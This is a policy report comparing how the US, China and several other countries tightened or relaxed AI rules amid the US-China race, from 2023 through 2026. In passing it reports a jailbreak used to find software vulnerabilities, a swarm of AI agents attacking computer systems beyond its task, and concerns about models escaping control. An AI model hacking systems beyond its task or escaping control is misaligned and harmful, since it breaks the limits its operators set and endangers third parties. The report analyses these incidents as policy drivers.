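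Ten days after the order, the government used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from the company's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Anthropic could guarantee compliance only by disabling both models for everyone. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let users search software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competing models shared it. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) notes that the models had launched only three days before the ban.

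A government that cared only about speed wouldn't have taken such a burdensome precaution. But the directive targeted foreigners' access to a dangerous capability, and rivalry can make a state more careful about such capabilities because a rival might use them against it. The directive is much weaker evidence of how the government would treat a model that might escape its developer's control. Two days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory tests that covered loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

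Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The voluntary reviews still went forward, and an official later said that the framework for them was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a more ambitious plan that did not get as far, a draft order for a self-regulatory organization covering developers of the most advanced models.

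### The call to slow down

On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers now had models worth studying.

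The plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because companies that coordinate may run into legal trouble.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

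Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training and that coordination could preserve the American lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with the call for pacing. Amodei and Altman also acknowledged the pressure to keep going. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese companies could eventually pull ahead and Altman's statement that American competitive pressure shouldn't "justify recklessness."

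Trump replied the next day, accepting the need for some guardrails but blaming "negative forces" for warning of things that wouldn't happen (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins." He also suggested that winning would help with the risks. His reply shows that he valued leading highly and thought the danger was low. Either view alone would be enough to reject a slowdown, so the reply doesn't show how much danger he would accept if he believed the warnings.

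House Speaker Mike Johnson said, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (quoted in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) presented this as an objection to regulation, but Johnson was rejecting a moratorium, a stronger measure than Amodei had proposed. Johnson wanted company leaders to meet with lawmakers and find a balance. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reported that he didn't expect Congress to lead.

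Hakeem Jeffries, the top House Democrat, drew the opposite conclusion and called for decisive action to slow development. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Both parties faced the same gap with China, so the gap can't explain their disagreement. But an opposition party can more easily demand a slowdown, since nobody will blame it for losing the lead.

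David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the companies that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. Companies can slow down without permission, but one that slows alone may lose customers to the others, which is why Amodei asked for government help with coordination. In Gan's model, one company's restraint reduced risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule did. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving. A leading company could benefit from rules that held back its competitors, but that doesn't make its warnings wrong.

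Bessent's statements show how hard it is to infer a state's risk tolerance from what officials say. On September 9, before Amodei's essay, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, this would make life under a Chinese lead as bad as disaster. In the example at the start of the report, where a state valued life under its rival's lead at 40, lowering that value to 0 would raise the highest acceptable risk from 50% to 82%. Yet a week later Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*).

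### The summit and the accord

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel to communicate about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs.

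In November Bessent said that the two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. It also doesn't let either country see how fast the other is moving, which the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's paper needed to pace each other. An incident channel could still keep an accident from becoming a military crisis without slowing either side down.

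On September 29, days after the summit, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
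- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no new legal duties, although it allows that laws might follow. None of its four layers limits speed or sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. It also reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

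Trump's remarks in November didn't settle how far the government would go. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. That condition is close to what the first claim predicts, since it makes caution depend on China's progress. But on November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026). That objection would apply even if China were years behind. The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation.

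### China writes rules while behind

China's decisions offer evidence of how a country that trails in AI behaves. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China published strict draft rules for generative AI. It issued the final version in July with six other agencies, including those responsible for economic planning and science.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
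|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using products that serve the public | Services to the public, with an exemption for research and internal use |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve its accuracy |
| Unlawful output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must correct the model, with no three-month deadline |
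| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for some violations | No separate scale of fines |
| Political content | Must reflect socialist core values | Must uphold socialist core values |

Under the final rules, the state would give equal weight to development and security. Chinese developers were well behind at the time, so the softening of the rules fits the prediction that a follower takes more risk when it is trying to catch up. Worry about a weak economy could also explain it. Some changes simply made the rules possible to follow, since no developer could guarantee that all its training data was accurate.

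The Chinese government kept control over the launch of AI services. Services that could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and file with regulators. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August. China was thus willing to delay its own companies by months while they were trying to catch up. Approvals later became routine, and 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024.

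China has made less progress on a general AI law. Its cabinet, the State Council, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the plan for 2025. This was a few months after DeepSeek's success, when a broad law might have looked like an unnecessary burden. But Chinese regulators had preferred narrow rules since before ChatGPT, so the timing may be a coincidence.

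Chinese regulators kept writing narrow rules after the start of 2025. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. In December 2025, regulators published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks. China therefore didn't respond to its companies' progress with general deregulation.

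### Political control and loss of control

Most of the binding Chinese rules deal with content. In February 2024, for example, a government standards committee issued technical requirements for generative AI. Providers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Models must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that they shouldn't answer. The first group of risks concerns political content, such as threats to the socialist system. Providers only have to pay attention to the risk that models might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, with no set test or passing score.

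A government can therefore be very cautious about what a chatbot says while accepting a large chance of an accident. Content rules also hinder a country in a race less than they seem to, because a developer can filter a finished model without slowing research on the next one.

Chinese officials have recently paid more attention to accidents. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for systems to warn of them and respond to emergencies. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control in some detail, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

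Xi took the same position in Washington, twelve days after Amodei's essay. ABC News quotes him as saying that AI should be "always under human control." But China did not promise at the summit to slow down. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, had hoped that researchers in China would reach the same conclusion and that a mutual slowdown would be easy to arrange. Beijing had reasons to be wary. Amodei intended a slowdown to preserve the American lead, which would require China to accept remaining behind. Wang had already interpreted the June order's system of trusted partners as an attempt to spread American standards through an exclusive circle.

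### What chip controls did to Chinese incentives

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Officials said they wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese military and surveillance systems. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had also said the country needed "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies.

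Export controls affect a follower's incentives in at least two ways. They slow it down, and a follower with no real chance of winning has less reason to cut corners on safety. But they also make dependence on the rival look more dangerous, which raises the value of catching up. Chinese behavior suggests that the second effect was strong. In 2024 the government created a 344-billion-yuan fund for the chip industry. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia was still allowed to sell them. Buying it would have allowed faster progress, so Beijing seems to have accepted a temporary slowdown in return for independence.

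The controls slowed Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to chips, not money. In November 2026 a new American rule extended the controls to foreign data centers that supply computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to those data centers completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

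None of this shows whether Chinese developers became more or less careful. A company with little computing power might drop safety tests to leave more of that power for training, or it might release fewer dangerous models because it can't build them. Measuring the effect would require knowing how much these companies spent on safety before and after the controls.

The controls also gave the United States more room to slow down, since a weaker China would take longer to catch up. American officials have instead tightened the controls and continued to cite China as a reason not to slow down.

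China has now proposed its own restrictions in a draft from October 16, 2026, which covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict the deployment of listed models abroad but not foreign access through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Another plausible aim is to protect an advantage, and China has more to protect now that its models are close to the frontier.

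### Did rules follow the gap or the incidents?

The first claim predicts that a leader will take more risk as the gap closes. The second predicts that it will take more care when its systems prove unreliable. These are the main federal decisions in order:

| Date | Decision | Direction | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Mandatory reports on the largest models | Tighter | ChatGPT's success, with Chinese developers well behind |
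| January 2025 | Revocation of that order | Looser | A campaign promise from July 2024 |
| July 2025 | Action plan | Mostly looser | DeepSeek R1 |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Looser | New state laws and the Senate's refusal to block them |
| June 2026 | Voluntary reviews, then the ban on foreign access to two models | Tighter | Mythos Preview, then a jailbreak |
| September 2026 | Voluntary accord on audits | Tighter | Accidental hacking by several companies' models |

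Changes in the US-China gap explain only some of these decisions. DeepSeek's success could have encouraged the two later decisions of 2025, but not the earlier promise to revoke Biden's order. The gap was narrowest in 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, yet federal policy became somewhat more cautious that year. Incidents and dangerous new capabilities explain the 2026 changes better than the gap does.

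Rivalry may still have affected US policy in 2026. A narrower gap between rivals raises the risk a state will accept, while incidents raise its estimate of the danger. If the gap narrowed and incidents occurred at the same time, the federal government could have tightened policy despite the rivalry, and might have tightened it much more without competition from China.

The precautions that survived are consistent with this. Audits, voluntary previews and an incident channel cause little delay. A 90-day review, a moratorium and limits on the pace of progress would have caused more, and none became federal policy. However, a government that feared only losing innovation would have made the same choices, which weakens the comparison.

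Chip controls make it easier to tell whether the American government is worried mainly about its own industry or about its rival. The controls cost American companies sales, so a government worried mainly about its industry would avoid them. Washington imposed them in 2022 and 2023, which points to rivalry. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue, which suggests that commercial interests sometimes come first.

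### Party, lobbying and regime security

Party ideology explains the revocation of reporting duties better than rivalry does, but it doesn't explain why nearly every Republican joined the Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban on state rules, or why the president who revoked those duties later asked for early access to models. Lobbying probably affected details such as the disputed length of the review. But companies disagreed, and Anthropic asked for stronger rules than it got.

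Regime security explains why China kept the content rules when it softened the rest of the 2023 draft. It might also make the party more cautious about AI that nobody can control. Officials use "controllable" for both concerns, which makes their statements hard to interpret.

### Whether there is a race at all

Some researchers think the idea of an AI race is misleading. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it could discourage safety work and make rivals more suspicious. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argued that military spending on AI was too small for an arms race in the usual sense, though Scharre still worried that militaries might test their systems too little.

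A further objection is that the two countries have different goals. American companies aim for AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for wide use, with a target of 70% adoption in key areas by 2027. If the benefits come mainly from use, neither country needs to build the most capable model first, and they would lose little if frontier development slowed.

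This argument is strongest against the idea of a single finish line, but weaker as a description of the competition in late 2026. DeepSeek has also made human-level AI its goal, both governments restrict or plan to restrict technology exports, and American leaders say that winning matters more than almost anything else. They could be wrong about the prize, but in the race models a mistaken belief in it is as dangerous as a correct one. The race metaphor can therefore help explain what governments do even if it is misleading about AI.

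### Why two cases can't settle the cause

The United States and China differ in political system, governing party, industry and position in the AI race, and any of these could explain a difference in their rules. Comparing each country with its own past helps only a little, because the gap between them narrowed at the same time as models became more dangerous and more companies reported incidents. The two countries also can't be compared with a leading AI state that has no rival, because none exists.

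The American and Chinese records aren't independent, because Chinese officials responded to American chip controls and American officials responded to DeepSeek and Moonshot. A country far behind both would make a better comparison, because it has no hope of taking the lead.

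## Why regulators outside the race have relaxed their rules

The European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea are well behind the United States and China in frontier AI, so moving faster wouldn't put them ahead. Yet all four have delayed, softened or dropped AI rules that they or their ruling parties had planned. A likely reason is that officials fear losing companies, investment, skilled people and new products to other countries.

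### How a country can relax its rules without a rival

AI companies can choose where to train models, build data centers and launch products, and they often remind governments of this. The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects several examples. OpenAI told the British government that investment and talent would go to places whose rules encourage AI development. Tech Nation, which supports British startups, told Parliament that 43% of the founders it had surveyed were considering moving their headquarters abroad. In 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. Such statements are poor evidence of how many companies would leave, but ministers have to decide on rules before they find out.

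The drawbacks of a strict rule are also easier to see than its benefits. A company can tell a minister how much it spends on compliance, and its departure makes the news. But someone whom biased software would have denied a loan never learns that a rule prevented it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which led to the EU's recent changes, shows this imbalance. It estimates that simpler AI rules could save €297.2 million to €433.2 million, or less than one euro per resident. It does not quantify the harm that the postponed duties might have prevented, and it has no impact assessment because the Commission considered the changes technical.

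Ministries responsible for economic growth add to the pressure on regulators. In January 2025 the British government endorsed all 50 recommendations of an AI plan by the tech entrepreneur Matt Clifford. One was to centralize AI regulation if the existing regulators didn't do enough to promote innovation, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*. *United Kingdom*, a guide by the law firm Ashurst, says that the government urged regulators to "rethink their appetite for risk." The EU aims to cut paperwork by at least 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium ones by 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Officials have to justify missing that target, but nobody counts the harms that a rule prevents.

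Suppose a rule would prevent harm worth 10 to a country and cost companies 4 to follow. A large developer might leave because of it, which would cost the country 50. The government should drop the rule if it thinks the chance of departure is above 12%, because a 12% chance of losing 50 cancels the rule's net benefit of 6. If officials notice only half of the harm prevented, the threshold falls to 2%. The calculation doesn't include a rival or the country's distance from the frontier. If every country adopted the same rule, the developer couldn't avoid it by leaving, and the government would keep it.

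Fear of losing innovation differs from fear of a strategic rival, which is about what another state could do with better AI. A government that fears a rival cares where departing companies go. Many of the British founders who talk of leaving have the United States in mind, and losing them to an ally is an economic problem rather than a military one. The two fears also lead to different policies. A government worried about a rival's army would spend on its own army or restrict exports, while one worried about losing innovation would make it cheaper for ordinary companies to comply with regulations.

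### What the four governments planned and did

| | Planned | In place by late 2026 | Delayed or softened | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties for high-risk AI from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products | The AI Act, including duties for general-purpose models | High-risk duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which would raise costs |
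| Britain | Binding rules for developers of the most powerful models | No law specifically on frontier AI | Ministers have put off a bill since 2024 | Acting alone could cost Britain access to frontier models |
| Japan | A ruling-party draft in 2024 with safety duties and penalties for frontier developers | The AI Promotion Act of 2025, which has no penalties | The binding duties in the draft | Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many people are anxious about it |
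| South Korea | Duties for high-impact and generative AI, with fines | The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | No fines for at least the first year, with few exceptions | Companies need time to prepare |

Some of the changes in the table are stronger evidence of relaxation than others. Britain and Japan dropped plans for binding rules, the EU weakened an existing law, and South Korea introduced new duties but with lenient enforcement.

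### Britain and access to other countries' models

Computing's *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'* reports that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had already proposed a legal duty to share test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. After Labour won, it planned a bill that would have required companies to submit their models to the government's AI institute for testing.

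British ministers had expected to introduce their AI bill before Christmas 2024, but delayed it until at least the summer of 2025. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cites Labour sources for the delay and says ministers didn't want to discourage investment, particularly from American companies. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* adds that they feared a backlash from the new American administration. In June 2025 ministers postponed the bill again to prepare a more comprehensive one. These accounts of motive come from the press, but they match the government's public policy. Clifford Chance (2025) notes that the government's action plan called Britain's flexible regulation a strength compared with more regulated places.

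By December 2026 the argument had changed from attracting companies to keeping access to their products. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that no single country could pass a law to regulate frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as worrying that with such a law Britain might have "lost access to the frontier models". He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, and said that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials also feared that if a new regulator were created, the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models, which companies provide voluntarily.

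A country can lose access to AI models overnight, as happened when Anthropic disabled two in June 2026, but the cause was an American security order, not a foreign safety law. Companies have also withheld products from Europe because of its rules, as Meta did with some models in 2024. Even so, a developer that already lets Britain test its models would have little reason to leave if a law made the tests compulsory. It would have more reason if the law also let officials block a release, or if the developer expected larger countries to copy the law.

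Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of a House of Commons committee on business and technology, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds has a stronger case if a law tries to control how American companies train models in America. If the law covers only what they sell in Britain, Reynolds's case depends on whether British customers are worth more to the companies than complying would cost.

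The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a broader case for regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models, incident reports or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The first of the ten gaps it identified was that Britain hasn't defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Reynolds could therefore reject a law without saying how much danger would justify one. The committee also defended regulation on economic grounds, arguing that people and companies won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it.

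The British government has also moved toward stricter rules. In October 2026 it said it would consider stronger protections against serious AI incidents, including loss of control, through a cybersecurity bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary." According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government then proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain might not need a separate AI law to get some of the powers that Reynolds's critics want. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) says the government couldn't agree on how far its rules should go or which risks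 they should cover.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that, for now, the British government wants an international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law. It plans to seek that agreement while it chairs the G20 in 2027. This fits a fear of losing access by acting alone, since a common rule would leave companies with fewer places to go. But waiting for an agreement would also let a government that doesn't want to regulate postpone the decision.

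### What the EU postponed and what it kept

The EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect in July 2026. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. The affected uses include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties begin on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

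The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late, as were some of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, and companies were supposed to show this by following the standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that starting in August 2026, before the standards and authorities were in place, would have risked a significant increase in costs. The Commission had proposed starting the duties when the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible. Lawmakers fixed those dates instead, which ruled out an earlier start but prevented a further delay if the standards are late again.

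The delay also exempts some systems for longer than 16 months. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply, but others can stay exempt. So a company that expects the rules to be expensive has a reason to launch early.

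Missing standards can't explain every change. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. It extends privileges for small companies to somewhat larger ones and moves AI in machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements to separate machinery rules. Companies must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure any particular level of it. The stated aim of these changes is to make the rules clearer or more proportionate while preserving the level of protection. Competitiveness is also a stated reason for some of the law's measures.

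Lawmakers rejected some of the Commission's plans for looser rules. The Commission wanted to drop the duty to register systems that companies had judged to be exempt from the high-risk category, but the final law keeps a simpler version of that duty. The Commission also wanted to make training in AI a task for governments, but the final law leaves companies with part of the responsibility.

The Omnibus also didn't postpone the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The EU therefore relaxed rules for the many companies that put AI into their own products and services, but kept its main rules for the few that build frontier models. If it had been trying to win the frontier race, it would have done better to loosen the rules for frontier developers. But most of the leading developers are American, so relaxing their duties might have helped Europe's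 competitors more than its own companies.

Britain did the reverse and gave up a frontier law without ever having rules like the EU's for ordinary uses. One explanation is that Britain's market is smaller. Few AI companies would abandon the EU's 450 million people to avoid its rules, but Britain has less to bargain with. This would explain why British ministers worry so much about losing access, but not why they didn't copy the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which the main developers already have to follow to sell in Europe.

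### A ban on nudification in the same law

The Omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers systems built for these purposes, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images when the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. It doesn't stop developers from building general image models.

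The Commission's proposal of November 2025 didn't include the ban. Over the following months, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualized images of women and children. Paul Weiss, a law firm, notes that the Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland opened investigations into such images. By May, lawmakers had agreed on the ban and the postponements in a single deal, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

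Europe's different treatment of nudification apps and hiring software doesn't prove that it tolerates discrimination more readily than sexual abuse, though that may be true. Tolerance depends on the expected gain, and a nudification app offers society almost none, so a government that disliked both harms equally would ban the app and allow the hiring software under conditions. Few legitimate companies lose much from the ban, whereas the high-risk duties affect employers, banks and manufacturers across the economy.

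Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because companies lacked precise standards to follow. But they gave companies only about four months to adopt "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against nudification, even though that wording is also vague. They seem to have accepted legal uncertainty where the victims were identifiable and the abuse was already in the news, but not where the harm consisted of many unfair decisions that nobody could easily trace to a machine.

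Labour's manifesto likewise promised both to regulate the most powerful models and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. In 2025 Parliament made it an offense to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but it has not passed rules for frontier models. Catastrophic risks resemble unfair hiring decisions in that they have no visible victim, at least until a disaster happens. These examples suggest that governments worried about innovation will keep or add rules against visible harms and be slower to address rare disasters, even when the expected damage from a disaster is larger.

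### Japan and South Korea

In early 2024 a working group in Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted a law for developers of the largest AI models. It would have required safety tests and reports to the government, with penalties for companies that didn't comply. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, has none of these requirements or penalties. Under the act, companies should cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, but the act only lets them offer guidance and advice. Other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply.

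According to the Cabinet Office's outline of the act, Japan adopted it because the country lags in developing and using AI and because many people are anxious about the technology. The government later said it wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Japan had few frontier developers that could leave, so its fear is better described as missing out on AI's benefits than as losing an existing industry. A similar worry came up in CIGI's exercise with Canadian officials.

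South Korea is the weakest example of relaxation, because it adopted broader binding duties than Japan or Britain. Its AI Basic Act requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage risks in uses such as health care, hiring and loans, and it imposes safety duties on developers of the very largest models. An earlier draft said that the government should allow AI products first and regulate them later. Lawmakers removed that principle after civil society groups and the national human rights commission objected.

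The science ministry then decided not to impose fines for at least the first year, except in serious cases, so that companies could prepare. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a large company might accept as a cost of doing business. The pause could be a sensible way to introduce a complicated law. Enforcement once it ends would suggest that the ministry mainly wanted to give companies time, while an extension would suggest that it was afraid of losing them.

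### Did the case against rules or the rules themselves fail?

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, argues that the industry and its allies have recast regulation as a barrier to innovation. It notes that companies called for regulation in 2023 and then opposed specific rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential, but within 15 months the company was lobbying against what AI Now calls a minor safety provision. AI Now also describes a drift toward deregulation in Europe, which it attributes to a rightward shift in elections, a growing focus on security and pressure from the Trump administration. In February 2025 the European Commission said it would withdraw a planned law to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

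Before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, AI Now expected European officials to weaken the AI Act mainly through how they applied it, since changing the text would look like giving in to Washington. They changed the text anyway, which supports AI Now's view that political resistance to regulation was growing. But an argument can be correct even if companies benefit from it, and lobbying alone can't explain why the technical standards were late.

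Abiri makes the most direct case against relaxing rules for the sake of competition. He calls the idea that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions:

- A short period of faster, unregulated development gives a country a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow companies enough to matter in the race.
- Getting the most advanced AI first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of hurrying.

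He argues that a lead wouldn't last, citing Stanford data showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a popular ranking shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in 13 months. He also disputes the assumption about safety, arguing that loose rules would encourage cyberattacks and disinformation soon, make biological weapons easier to build later, and eventually lead states to deploy AI that they can't control. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation" because rivals that all relax their rules would all become less secure.

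The shrinking gap supports Abiri's argument less than Abiri suggests. If leads last only months, coming first is worth less, but a delay of a few months is also enough to lose the lead. Neither point applies to governments that never expected to lead. A British minister could agree with everything Abiri says about the arms race and still oppose an AI law for fear of losing access to American models.

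Governments can relax AI rules because they fear that strict rules slow companies down, even if that fear is wrong. Abiri argues that good rules can speed up development by making requirements predictable, though some of his evidence is about finance and medicine or comes from companies describing their own programs. He also concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and says that Britain's delay reflected legitimate concern about scaring off investment.

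That concession is close to the view that Europe's original rules were the problem. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from an association of technology companies, argues that the missing standards and guidance justified a pause, and that lawmakers should then check whether the AI Act works in practice. The association has an interest in lighter rules, but the official text supports several of its points, including that the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for companies to tell whether it applied to them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) thought that talk of a general turn toward American-style deregulation was overstated, because the Commission's package was narrow and technical.

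Others saw a larger retreat. The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* called the changes "structural concessions." According to Linklaters, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems described the wider digital package, which also covers data protection, as the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years.

Bad design explains the postponement better than it explains the rest of the Omnibus. If missing standards had been the only problem, the Commission would have changed the dates and left the scope of the rules alone. But cutting duties that turned out to be unclear or duplicated doesn't prove that it tolerates more risk, if the remaining rules give the same protection. To find out, the Commission would need to compare how often high-risk systems cause harm during the delay and after it, which its estimate of savings doesn't measure.

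### How well the cases test the race explanation

These four cases suggest that a country's own chance of leading is not the only thing that makes it accept more risk. The EU is the best evidence, because it relaxed duties for hiring software, credit scoring and machinery, which would not help it overtake the United States in frontier AI. Fear of a military rival explains the EU's changes even less well, because the AI Act never applied to systems used only for military purposes.

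The EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea all still use the language of the race. The Commission says it wants to make the EU "a global leader in AI." Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2025) traces the Commission's digital package to reports, above all Mario Draghi's, that urged Europe to catch up with the leaders in digital technology. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* promises to make the country an "AI superpower." Japan's act describes AI as important for national security, and South Korea's government wants the country to be among the top three AI powers.

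Such phrases don't all mean the same thing. The EU talks of leadership, but the rules it relaxed mostly concern the use of AI. South Korea has funded a program to build its own competitive models, so its ambition may affect how it regulates them. South Korea is therefore a poorer test than the EU of how a country behaves when it has no hope of leading.

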